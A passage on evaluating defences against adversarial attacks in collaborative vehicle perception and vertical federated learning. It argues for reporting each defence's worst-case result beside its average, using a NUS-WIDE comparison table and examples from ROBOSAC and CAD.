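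$$\max_{\delta}\ L(\delta) \qquad \text{subject to } s(\delta) \le \tau$$

Suppose PGD would lower AP to 0.10, but the defence always catches it and the ego vehicle falls back on its own perception, which has an AP of 0.60. An attack that stays below the detection threshold and lowers AP to 0.45 is much weaker than PGD without the defence, but does more damage with it. If the defence uses several scores, as GLST does, the attacker has to satisfy a condition for each.

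Some cells set upper limits on others, so a score above its limit points to a faulty test. A defence should never score higher against an attacker with more knowledge or more participants than against a weaker one, provided the aim, the size limit and the test cases are the same. On the phone-and-watch data, projection scored 53.6 percent when the time-of-day participant ran PGD, and 75.2 percent when the audio and phone-state participants also sent nothing. The score against up to three attackers is therefore at most 53.6 percent, since they could use the first attack alone. The score under a targeted attack is likewise an upper limit for the corresponding "any error" cell.

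### Reading the worst cell beside the average

*Supplemental Material for CoPur* contains two further tests on NUS-WIDE, in which the first participant is silent while the fourth attacks. Together with the two tests at the start of this section, they give four results per defence. The average and the worst result cover all four, in percent:

| Defence | Flipping, one silent | PGD, one silent | Average | Worst |
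|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7 | 4.2 | 34.7 | 4.2 |
| Manifold projection | 52.1 | 70.7 | 67.1 | 52.1 |
| Randomised smoothing | 62.8 | 5.1 | 44.6 | 5.1 |
| Randomised ablation | 73.6 | 60.9 | 69.3 | 60.9 |
| Adversarial training | 69.2 | 4.6 | 40.7 | 4.6 |
| Purification | 74.1 | 71.8 | 77.9 | 71.8 |

Projection and ablation have about the same average score, but ablation's worst result is nearly nine points higher, so it is safer if the attacker can choose the attack. Smoothing raises the average by ten points compared with no defence, but makes almost no difference to the worst result. The average for adversarial training combines scores from separately trained models, so it doesn't describe any real system.

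An average also depends on which attacks the researchers included. In the vehicle comparison, ROBOSAC's average success rate is 29.4 percent over the six attacks, but 15.2 percent without Tu and colleagues' attack, which every defence stops. CAD averages 79.1 percent, and its worst result is 32.0 percent. Adding ten more attacks that are easy to detect would raise CAD's average to 92 percent and leave its worst result unchanged.

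The lowest of several uncertain results is likely to be low partly by chance, and projection's 52.1 percent has a spread of 16.7 points. The tester should therefore repeat the worst cell with newly trained models and fresh recordings before quoting it. It also makes sense to report the worst result separately for each level of attacker knowledge.

For purification on NUS-WIDE, a fair report would give an average of 77.9 percent and a worst result of 71.8 percent, with at most two of the four participants dishonest. It would also list the types of attack that have no results: attacks from a substitute model, white-box attacks by several participants working together, white-box attacks that seek any error, and all adaptive attacks.
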